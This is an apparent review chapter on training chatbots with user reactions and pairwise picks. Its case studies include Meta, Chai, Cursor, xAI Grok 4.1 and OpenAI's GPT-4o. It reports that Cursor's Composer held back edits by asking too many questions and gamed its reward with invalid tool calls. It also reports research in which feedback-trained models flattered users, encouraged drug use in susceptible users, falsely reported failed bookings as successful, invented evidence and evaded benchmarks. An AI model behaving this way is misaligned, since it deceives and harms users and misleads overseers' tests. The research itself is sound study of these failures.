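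Nie and colleagues made annotators' side-by-side rankings their main reward and used some of the user signals only to help select training examples. Engagement among active users still fell by 2.9% in the live test of the twelfth version, even though that version beat its predecessor in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on user traffic. Successful versions usually win 50–65% of these comparisons, and the researchers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning of over-optimization.

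### Chai and longer conversations

Chai is an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues tested user feedback on Chai with best-of-four sampling. This meant they didn't need to retrain the chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model tuned on novels.

The researchers got their training labels from ordinary use. One method labelled a reply good if the user kept talking and bad if it was the last, or one of the last few, before the user left. Another labelled a reply bad if the user regenerated it. They compared these methods over 30 days, giving each its own group of new users.

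| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model trained to keep people talking lengthened conversations the most but did the least to bring users back. A company that tracked only conversation length would therefore have chosen it.

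According to the paper's abstract, conversations grew by up to 70%, but the largest increase in its results is about 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. Adding a reward model alone produced an increase of at most about 51%. The paper also still has an "X" in place of some results, so its figures deserve some caution.

Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length (+1.2%, ±2.5 points). One that predicted ratings of three stars or more lengthened conversations by 9.8%. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding the ones users would rate highest.

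The researchers also measured the effect of speed, which Arena's votes can't isolate. Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6.1%.

Chai and Meta rewarded nearly opposite endings to conversations. If a gardener got a good answer and left satisfied, Chai's method would count the departure against the last reply, while Meta's would count a heart on that same goodbye in its favour. Chai's experiment didn't measure whether longer conversations benefited users.

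### Cursor's Tab and Composer

Programmers see a suggested edit in their own code before they accept it, so their feedback should be a better guide to quality than a heart is. Cursor's Tab learned from these decisions, and it then made fewer suggestions and had a larger share of them accepted. Other companies had used acceptance data more cautiously. Jackson and colleagues describe a filter in GitHub Copilot, a rival coding tool, that calculated a score from 11 features of the situation and showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. They guess that the score predicted whether the programmer would accept the suggestion. Cursor instead used the feedback to change the model that wrote the suggestions.

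Cursor's Composer model handles longer and harder tasks, which involve reading files, running commands and editing several parts of a program. In each five-hour cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, updates the model based on users' reactions, and releases the new version if it doesn't do significantly worse on automated tests.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor gives no margins of error. The model also responded 10.3% faster. Some of the drop in complaints may reflect that speed rather than better code, since delays alone shortened conversations at Chai.

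Composer also learned two bad behaviours. The first was sending invalid tool calls (commands to other software). Cursor had been discarding examples that contained invalid calls, so they never received a negative reward. On tasks where Composer was likely to fail, a genuine attempt would probably have received one, so training made invalid calls more common. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

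Composer also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward couldn't penalize Composer for code it hadn't written. Tab could hold back too, but its reward favoured any suggestion that was likely enough to be accepted. Cursor says the incentive to hold back never reversed in Composer's reward. Without a change to the reward, the model would have made far fewer edits, but Cursor noticed the shift through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

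At Meta, training on heart reactions halved the number of follow-up questions the model asked. Cursor's reward led its model to ask too many. Both results depended on which reactions each company counted, so neither shows how often users want to be asked questions.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, had bought Cursor by July 2026. Cursor has since renamed the product Grok Build.

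### The companies' case for user feedback

The companies mainly argue that paid annotators aren't the people using the product. Annotators follow researchers' guidelines, and Meta's researchers argue that annotators' judgements often don't match the varied goals and values of real users. Irvine and colleagues add that ranking tens of thousands of replies is slow and expensive, and that annotators may struggle to say which replies are engaging. For instance, someone who doesn't want an AI companion may be a poor judge of whether someone else would enjoy talking to one.

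Annotators also disagree. Nie and colleagues asked three people to judge each pair of replies and trained reward models on the results. When they tested the models against one randomly chosen annotator's verdicts, training barely improved accuracy over a baseline of about 59%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from about 67% to 71–73%. So individual annotators' judgments are noisy, but a reward model can still learn something from them.

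Companies usually train coding models in simulated environments, but Cursor says a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. Real users have their own half-finished projects, change their minds, and notice when a tool wastes their time. Cursor therefore argues that each attempt at reward hacking is in effect a bug report. But this works only if the reward reflects users' annoyance. Users had presumably disliked the broken tool calls, but Cursor had been throwing those examples away. Cursor also still uses simulation, and it used 25 times as many artificial tasks for a later model, Composer 2.5, as for Composer 2.

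The GPT-4o episode supports the companies' case in one respect, because users found within days a problem that OpenAI's automated tests had missed. But they reported it mostly through public complaints, which gave more detail than a thumbs-down can.

The argument about representation also applies to users' reactions. Only 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so hearts reflect the people who like to give them and the moments that prompt them to, such as saying goodbye. Feedback from this small group is more authentic than feedback from annotators, but not necessarily more representative.

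### How much these cases say about picks

Of these cases, OpenAI's decision to release HH is the one where picks in the strict sense most likely mattered. Employees said that users preferred HH's responses in the A/B tests, which include side-by-side comparisons, so picks probably counted in its favour. If so, they helped a bad version reach everyone, but nothing in OpenAI's statements suggests that picks made HH flattering.

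Meta's researchers tested whether feedback on single answers can train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would choose. They took a public set of comparisons, randomly removed one answer from each pair, and labelled the remaining answer good if the rater had chosen it and bad if not. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at predicting choices than one trained on full pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples. But the labels still came from raters who had seen both answers, so the experiment doesn't show that people give hearts to the same answers they would pick from a pair.

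Picks should avoid some of the problems with hearts and thumbs. Both candidates follow the same conversation, so the user's mood, the activity and the moment in the chat affect them equally. If a gardener is still asking about watering, a cheerful farewell will probably lose to an answer about watering. Picks can still reward flattery, because one candidate can flatter more than the other.

The feedback at Chai and Cursor is less like a side-by-side pick. A Chai user who regenerates a reply rejects it before seeing the alternative, and Chai's labels didn't record which of the two the user preferred. A programmer who accepts a suggestion from Cursor's Tab chooses between an edit and no edit. The most direct evidence about training on actual side-by-side picks is still Midjourney's brief admission that volunteers' rankings sometimes raised its video model's error rate.

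Among published results on model releases, xAI's comes closest to measuring users' picks. In the first two weeks of November 2025, xAI quietly gave early builds of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of users. During the rollout it ran "continuous blind pairwise evaluations on live traffic", in which the new model won 64.78% of comparisons against the old one. The wording suggests that users judged the answers, though raters or another model could have judged answers to the same requests. Grok 4.1 also took first place on Arena's text leaderboard.

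For the same release, xAI (2025) measured how often the model lied and how sycophantic it was. The sycophancy score rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for Grok 4.1 with reasoning (The Decoder) and 0.23 without it (Gizmodo). The deception rate rose from 0.43 to 0.49 and 0.46, respectively. Grok 4.1 won almost two-thirds of its comparisons while its sycophancy score roughly tripled. But it also expressed more empathy, and one release isn't enough to tell which of these changes won the comparisons.

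## Can a model shape what users choose?

A model can learn which users reward which behaviour, and using a model can change what people like, though theories of retraining on picks usually treat users' tastes as fixed. In one simulation, a chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% of users who rewarded it while treating the others well. Evidence from real people is more mixed, because their preferences do shift after weeks with a chatbot, but sometimes away from the style it used.

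### Finding the users who reward bad behaviour

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the simulated users talked with the chatbot and rated its answers, and the researchers used those ratings to train the next version.

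The researchers chose situations in which a user might reward a bad answer. Some users were tempted by drugs or theft and approved of a chatbot that encouraged them. Others disliked hearing that their flight booking had failed, but couldn't see the booking tool's error message. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had gone through. It also agreed with extreme political opinions.

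Most people struggling with addiction presumably don't want a chatbot to encourage it. The researchers therefore made only some of those users susceptible, with background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when susceptible users made up 2% of all users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

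The formula for the RLHF optimum shows why a chatbot can learn to flatter even a small group of users. Suppose a gardening chatbot flatters the user in 10% of its answers. For 98% of users, an honest answer earns 1 point more than a flattering one, and for the other 2% it earns 1 point less. If the chatbot can't tell the two groups apart, training at β = 0.2 cuts flattery to about 0.1%. If the conversation reveals which group the user is in, the chatbot flatters the 2% in 94% of its answers and the rest in fewer than 0.1%. Across all users, flattery still falls from 10% to 2%, so a developer who checks only the average would see a large improvement.

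Williams and colleagues found that standard tests also failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

The researchers also tried two remedies during training. The first was to mix in examples from public safety datasets. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but they did improve the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. The second was to use another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot went from lying about failed bookings to trying to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

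The experiment used thumbs ratings, but a reward model trained on picks also takes the conversation as input and could learn the same cues. Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them. The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers decided in advance what the simulated users would reward. They didn't test the training on real users, partly for ethical reasons, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would reward such answers.

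### Winning over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closer to training on picks. Their models wrote two versions of a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post about a news story. GPT-4o-mini played twenty audience members, who each chose one version, and the model trained on the majority's choice. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

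The table gives results for the second version, which usually won over the audience more often. The win rate is against the same model before training, so 50% would mean no change.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Misleading or false texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
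| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Accuracy fell in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to be truthful. In one case, a post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Campaign statements also became more populist.

The paper's summary makes the trade-off look starker than the table does. It pairs a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the table. For sales, it pairs a 6.3% gain with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, the 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama and the 22.3% rise in disinformation from Qwen. Some of the changes are also tiny, such as Qwen's rise of about four misleading sales pitches in 1,024.

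The results also depended on how El and Zou described the audience members. When they used age, income and similar traits instead of biographies, misleading sales pitches and populism still increased, but election disinformation barely changed on average.

Real people compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after training and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56%), close to its win rate with the simulated audience. This shows that training on simulated picks can make real people more likely to choose a model's descriptions. It doesn't show that people were choosing falsehoods, because training made only about 0.3% more of the descriptions misleading, far too few to explain a 6-point advantage.

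A later experiment, reported in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger increase in false claims. It used records of historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small model argued for conviction using a fixed list of evidence, and another model played the juror. Training rewarded the prosecutor according to how much the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt rose. With a sceptical juror, the prosecutor went from inventing about one claim per case to more than six. After training, nearly all cases with the sceptical juror contained false information, compared with 73% with a neutral juror. An audience that is harder to convince can therefore lead a model to invent more if the audience can't check the claims.

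#### A test on real beliefs

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how models changed the opinions of 76,977 UK adults. Across three experiments, participants discussed political issues with models instructed to persuade them. The researchers trained a reward model on more than 56,000 of these conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

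This raised the persuasive effect of two open models by an average of 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9. The gain for commercial models was only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies differed less. Training on 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference. Overall, methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In one experiment, 36–42% of the opinion change from talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

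The results on targeting individuals are less alarming. Giving models information about a person's views and background made them only 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no method of doing so added more than 1 point. But the study tested whether tailored arguments persuade people better, not whether a model can find the few users who reward harmful answers.

It also deliberately trained models to persuade. Training on users' picks rewards changing a user's mind only when that makes the user more likely to choose the answer. In the booking example, a user who no longer wants to fly has less reason to complain about a failed booking.

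### Influence without a plan

In the thumbs experiment, the chatbot's habit of encouraging only susceptible users arose from random sampling, although it can look like a plan to exploit them. Some answers happened to be slightly more encouraging than others, susceptible users rated those higher, and training made similar answers more likely. Over several rounds, these small differences added up to a consistent way of treating those users.

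In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that people's choices can reward a trait they don't want when it accompanies better answers.

A model's explanation of its answers doesn't settle whether it had a plan. When Williams and colleagues had their trained chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful answers as good for the user, and it often described manipulating people for their own benefit. But the chatbot had not written out reasoning during training, and a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produces its answers, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion about intent.

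In the courtroom experiment, the researchers asked the model whether claims it had invented were true. It recognized some as false, and the researchers count those claims as deception, but it accepted others as true. Later versions accepted more of the same claims. Training had made the model invent more and made it worse at recognizing its inventions as false, so looking only for deliberate lies would miss some of them.

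### When tastes follow the model

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study what happens if people come to like whatever a model shows them. Their model adds a step to the retraining that Ferbach and colleagues studied. After each round of picking from K candidates and retraining, users' tastes move towards the new model's answers:

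new taste = (1 − v) × old taste + v × average features of the new model's answers

The features could be tone, topic or style. A candidate scores higher when its features more closely match users' current taste, and v sets how quickly tastes change.

The tomato chatbot from the earlier example starts with 60% confident answers and 40% plain ones, and users have no preference between them. If users' tastes were fixed, the share of confident answers would stay at 60%. Suppose instead that their preference, measured as the Bradley–Terry gap between the styles, moves a fifth of the way each round towards the share of confident answers minus the share of plain ones.

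After the first round, the gap is 0.04 in favour of confidence. This slightly raises the share of confident answers, which strengthens the preference and so raises the share again. With two candidates, confident answers pass 90% in the fifteenth round and eventually take over. If the chatbot had started with 60% plain answers, the plain style would have taken over in the same way. In both cases, users would end up preferring the winning style in 73% of mixed pairs, so a company that surveyed them at that point would conclude that it had given them what they wanted.

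This happens faster with more candidates, because users more often have both styles to choose from. With a very large number of candidates, confident answers pass 90% in the tenth round. Wei, Xie and colleagues prove a similar result for many kinds of answer. If a model already gives one answer often enough and users' taste is close enough to it, the share of all other answers shrinks towards zero, and more candidates speed this up.

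#### How other data prevents lock-in

Reference data, meaning training data that doesn't come from users' picks, can prevent an early lead from deciding the outcome. It pulls the model back each round, as it does when users' tastes are fixed, and here that also limits how far their tastes move. With enough reference data, where the model and its users end up doesn't depend on where they started.

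Suppose the tomato chatbot's reference data contains equal numbers of confident and plain answers. If users choose between two candidates, the chatbot always returns to an even split as long as picks make up less than 80% of its training data. With a very large number of candidates, that threshold drops to two-thirds. If picks make up 90% of the data and there are two candidates, whichever style had the early lead settles at about 87% of the chatbot's answers.

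The paper's general guarantee has a much stricter limit because it relies on worst-case bounds. In the tomato example, it requires picks to make up less than 0.3% of the data. With the settings of the paper's main image experiments, the limit would be less than one part in ten billion, so the guarantee doesn't cover those experiments.

#### Images and news stories

Those experiments used an image generator and the ten CIFAR-10 classes. In each round, the model produced 10,000 pictures, and a simulated chooser kept 5,000 for training. When the chooser initially preferred airplanes, their share rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When it initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. When original pictures made up 90% of the training data, all ten classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

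The researchers also looked for a cheaper mix of reference data that would keep four classes at 8% or more each. When reference data split equally among all ten classes made up half the training data, all four fell short. Raising that share to 80% worked but cost 65,600 units under their assumed prices. A mix chosen by their algorithm also worked, made up a third of the training data and cost about 44,000 units. They report that tests with GPT-2, an early language model, on news stories in four categories support the theory.

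The main image experiments provide little evidence about changing tastes. The chooser favoured airplanes from the start, and its taste moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round. A chooser with a fixed taste for airplanes would probably have produced much the same result. No people took part in any of the experiments, and the researchers assumed the rule for how tastes change rather than measuring it.

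### How people's preferences changed

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured how four weeks of talking to a chatbot affected people's preferences. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user to varying degrees. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed feelings and talked about itself, while the least was cold and formal. Each of 2,028 UK adults talked to one version every weekday.

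After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and warmed to the formal ones. Users of the formal versions changed as the drift equation predicts, but users of the relationship-seeking versions changed in the opposite direction. Picks from people's first conversations would therefore overstate how much they enjoy a relationship-seeking style in the long run.

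People who had talked to relationship-seeking versions, however, expressed more interest in future AI companionship, by about 6 points. Across all versions, 23% of participants became sadder about conversations ending while enjoying the chatbot less. A company that measured demand might keep the relationship-seeking style even as people enjoyed it less.

Conversations can also change whom people want to talk to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for 28 days. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal topics, but didn't rise among those assigned impersonal ones. People whose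 chatbot validated their feelings more often were also more likely to choose AI afterwards, although the researchers didn't deliberately vary how often the chatbot did this. The result fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that users of an agreeing chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their social interactions. In *Tailored to you* (2026), another study over repeated sessions, people in every group came to see their chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it.

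Neither Kirk's study nor Shi's measured how people's picks between answers changed, so neither gives a value for v. But changing preferences can cause trouble for a model's developer even if they don't follow the model. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that some people's judgements were unstable over time. Models trained on those people's earlier answers made more errors, and in three of four tests their predictions got worse as time passed.

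What people say they want from AI seems more stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants from the PRISM study reread instructions they had written for a hypothetical AI model about 22 months earlier, and 488 of 530 (92%) said the instructions still represented their preferences. Seeing their old instructions may have encouraged them to agree. Stated principles also reveal little about tastes in style, such as the preference for longer answers in PRISM's original ratings.

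## What makes user choices a safer training signal?

Developers can easily remove some errors from users' picks by randomising the order of the answers and letting people reject both. Errors of judgement are harder to fix. The best-tested remedy is to ask people again once they know how the advice turned out, but the training in those tests used simulated customers. The effects of some other ideas, such as having someone other than the user judge the answers, have not yet been measured.

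### Order, ties and rejections

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code editor extension that shows two suggested completions, one above the other. Programmers press Tab to accept the top one, Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keep typing to refuse both. The order was random, yet users who accepted a completion took the top one 86% of the time. They took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top completion and 9 to accept the bottom one, so the researchers doubt that people were pressing Tab automatically. But 6 seconds is long enough to read one short completion and ignore the other.

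Randomising the order stops any model from gaining by its position, but it doesn't make up for users who pick without comparing. Suppose some users always take the top completion and the rest compare the two. For the top one to win 86% of the time, 72% of picks must come from people who don't compare. If those who do compare prefer the better completion 60% of the time, the better completion wins only 52.8% of all picks when the order is randomised. A developer then needs about 13 times as many picks to detect the difference as they would if everyone compared.

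*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) applied a stricter filter to the same platform's logs, keeping only picks of the second completion. In the example, this discards 86% of the data but restores the 60% preference, because everyone left has compared the answers. Real users are more varied than those in the example, and some may look at the second completion only when the first is obviously broken, which would leave mostly easy comparisons.

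The effect of position may also differ between models. According to LMArena's blog post *Copilot Arena*, users accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's completions 23.4% of the time from the bottom position, compared with 12.8% for a Gemini model, though Claude's completions may simply have been better.

Position affects votes on public forums too. Stack Exchange listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest until August 2009, when it switched to random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found that users were up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when it came first than when the order was random.

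A tie button means people with no preference don't have to invent one. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30–40% of votes in three collections of Arena data were ties. Rating systems usually treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally good and move their scores closer together. Ignoring ties when updating the scores made predictions of later votes, including ties, 0.5–3% more accurate on average, depending on the rating system. Ties were about a third more likely on very easy or highly objective questions, but hardly more likely when the models had similar ratings. Someone ranking models can therefore probably ignore ties. But a reward model scores individual answers, and a tie is still evidence that the user saw little difference between the two they compared.

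A "both are bad" button addresses the complaint that users must choose between two wrong answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, assume that voters press it when even the better answer falls below their standard, which can change. They analysed 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of unchanged models. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among votes that appeared to come from the same person. But when voters in 2024 did choose a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often throughout the year.

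A developer who judged models by rejections alone would have missed a lot of progress. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers at a similar rate (20.6% of the time, against 19.4%). Developers can correct for rising standards by keeping some unchanged models in the comparison. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift from other models' votes and subtracted it, the average rise for an unchanged model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

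The button helps only if users notice that both answers are bad. If a fungus is killing the tomato plant but both answers confidently give overwatering as the cause, the gardener has no reason to press the button.

### The wording of the question

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025) tested whether training people or rewording the question changes what they choose. Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle gains and loses points as it crosses a grid towards a goal, then compared pairs of short routes. One route could earn more points straight away while the other made better progress towards the goal, so participants' choices depended on whether they were judging by points or progress.

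The researchers taught some participants to add up the points earned so far, and others to judge how far each route fell short of the best possible play. Each group's choices moved significantly towards the rule it had learned. In a second game, only the lesson about adding up points still had a significant effect. The researchers suspect that the other rule was too tiring to apply.

Rewording the question had less effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but significant shift towards counting points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant shift. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question designed to promote one rule significantly shifted people towards a different one.

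These results are tentative because the training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people per group. The significance tests also compared individual choices rather than people, and each person made dozens of choices. Following the intended rule didn't guarantee a better learned reward. People trained to count points did so, but the rewards learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly.

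The researchers knew which choices were right because they had set the points. A chatbot company has no such score, so if it rewords the question to get "better" picks, it is deciding what better means. Leaving the question vague doesn't hand that decision to users either, because pooling their picks can mean averaging answers to different questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical.

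It seems more honest to ask users a specific question they can answer, and to leave the answer to them. A gardener with a sick plant can say which reply was easier to follow or better fitted the plant's situation, but could only guess which diagnosis is correct.

### Who judges, and with what help

If people favour answers that agree with them, a company might reduce sycophancy by having someone other than the person who wrote the request choose between the answers. Lambert lists this as an open research question, inspired by John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, and reports no measured effect.

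Having someone other than the user choose between answers wouldn't stop judges from being fooled. In Sharma and colleagues' test of common misconceptions, people judging replies to somebody else sometimes preferred a convincing falsehood to a correction. An outside judge also wouldn't know things that only the user knows, such as whether the tomato is in a pot. Lambert notes that a conversation has to continue from the chosen answer in real time, so waiting for an outside judge after every reply isn't really workable. A company could still send finished conversations to outside judges and compare their choices with the users' own, to measure how much the preference for agreement depends on who is judging.

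Raters can also get help from AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a fact-checking assistant that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and produces quotations, reasoning and a verdict. The quotations let a rater check a claim without doing all the research. But a busy rater may just copy the verdict, and then the human judgement adds nothing.

In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story they hadn't read. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers gave one side a rhetorical advantage, such as extra length, needless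 jargon or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

On average, judges did little better than a coin toss, although they earned a bonus for being right. They chose correctly 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain all of this difference, because the study used only four stories and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, which may just have been easier.

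Nobody in the experiment judged the stories without a debate, so it doesn't show that debate makes people worse at judging. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which debate helped judges who lacked expertise or information. They also used only rhetorical tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge. Still, only 30% of participants could tell which side had used a trick, so reading a second argument doesn't reliably protect people from a misleading first one.

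Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The first group may simply have been better at detective puzzles. But a company could easily test whether citing evidence helps by asking some users to mark the sentence that decided their pick, then checking whether they choose correct answers more often.

### Asking again after the outcome

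Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot served its customers much better when the simulated judge saw an outcome before choosing. The researchers explain that this can work even if the simulated outcome is sometimes wrong. A judge who doesn't know the outcome has to predict it, and the chatbot can make that prediction more favourable by lying about the product. If a separate model simulates the outcome without seeing the conversation, that model can still make mistakes, but the chatbot can't cause them.

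Liang and colleagues also found the benefit outside shopping when they tested their models on TrustLLM, a set of questions about hallucination, sycophancy and privacy that they had not used in training.

| Model | Avoiding hallucination (higher is better) | Sycophancy (lower is better) | Declining to reveal private information (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.44 | 0.685 | 0.62 |
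| Trained on immediate picks | 0.43 | 0.700 | 0.58 |
| Trained on picks after a simulated outcome | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.71 |

The changes in sycophancy are small, but on all three measures the two kinds of feedback moved the model in opposite directions.

People can't recognise every kind of bad advice in hindsight. In the experiment with real people, participants learned whether a product met their needs only if they bought it. A chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase would therefore get no complaint. The same problem would arise in real products whenever bad advice leads people not to act, such as when someone doesn't apologise to a friend.

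Hindsight also makes side-by-side comparison harder, because the gardener follows only one feeding schedule. Three weeks later, only that answer has an outcome. A follow-up message could ask whether the plant had recovered, but the gardener would be rating a single answer, and the weather would affect the result too. With enough gardeners following each kind of advice, the weather would largely average out. The developer would still have to allow for who replied, since people whose plants had died might be more eager to answer, or might have stopped using the chatbot.

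### Correcting the reward

Developers can also leave the picks as they are and change what a reward model learns from them. To remove the effect of length, they can give it a separate term during training:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ × difference in length)

Here r is the reward, γ is the effect of length and σ again turns a gap into a probability. The developer then drops the last term and trains the chatbot on r alone.

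This resembles Arena's style adjustment but is harder with a reward model. Arena gives each chatbot one score, which can't change with the length of a particular answer. A reward model takes the answer as input and can infer its length from the text, so r may absorb the preference that γ was meant to capture. The developer also has to stop r from rising with length, which may penalise long answers that deserve to win. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that even a successful correction could push the model towards other cues that users like.

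*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a paper on leaderboards, argues that evaluation by preference favours answers that seem helpful and does little to limit factual errors, dishonesty and harm. In some subjects, software can check whether an answer is correct. Lambert describes building training pairs in which the preferred answer to a maths problem is correct and the rejected one is wrong. The same method works for explicit instructions. If a user asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", a poem written to that rule is preferred and one written without it is rejected.

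How a developer combines a check with users' picks also matters. If the developer adds the two scores, as in Meta's weighted rewards, a wrong answer can still score well by being charming enough. A developer can instead discard any pick whose chosen answer fails the check. Suppose users choose a confident wrong answer over a right one 25% of the time, and the check catches 80% of those wrong answers. Wrong answers then make up about 6% of the remaining picks. The true figure would probably be higher, because the check is more likely to miss an error that fools users than an average error.

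Giving some people's choices more weight than others' is risky because one person's ratings can be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who gave very different scores to similar material. One PRISM participant scored the same exchange, "Hello" answered by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. PRISM participants saw several answers at once, so the other answers may explain some of the variation. But in a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

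Removing the least consistent raters from the second collection changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. More consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher out of 100, so the filter made the overall judgement stricter. The scale may explain part of this, because someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers didn't test whether the filter produces a better reward model. Until someone does, a developer who uses such a filter to remove careless raters may be selecting stricter ones without realising it.

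Weighting picks by subject is easier to defend. Few people have strong preferences about greetings, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding ratings on such material or giving them less weight. A company could similarly count users' picks fully for birthday poems and much less for drug doses.

### Blocking a release

All these corrections can fail without anyone noticing, so the last chance to catch a problem is before release. When OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update, the tests that could stop a launch mainly covered direct harms by malicious users. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception, but mostly used them to track progress. In May 2025, it promised to consider blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when "metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

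Under OpenAI's promise, a few testers' misgivings can outweigh the approval of many users. This is the right approach to a fault that users enjoy, because their approval doesn't show that the fault is absent. But OpenAI set no numerical threshold and kept the decision for itself. A measurement protects users only if a bad result has consequences. xAI, for example, released Grok 4.1 even though the model's sycophancy score had roughly tripled.

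OpenAI also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase in which users would try some models before launch and give direct feedback. These volunteers wouldn't be typical users, which might help, since the users in the A/B test had liked the flattering update.

Tests also have to be large enough to find rare behaviour. If a model encourages a harmful plan in one conversation in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 suitable conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They also need to include the users most likely to receive such encouragement. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment treated most simulated users well, so adding more of those users would have revealed very little.

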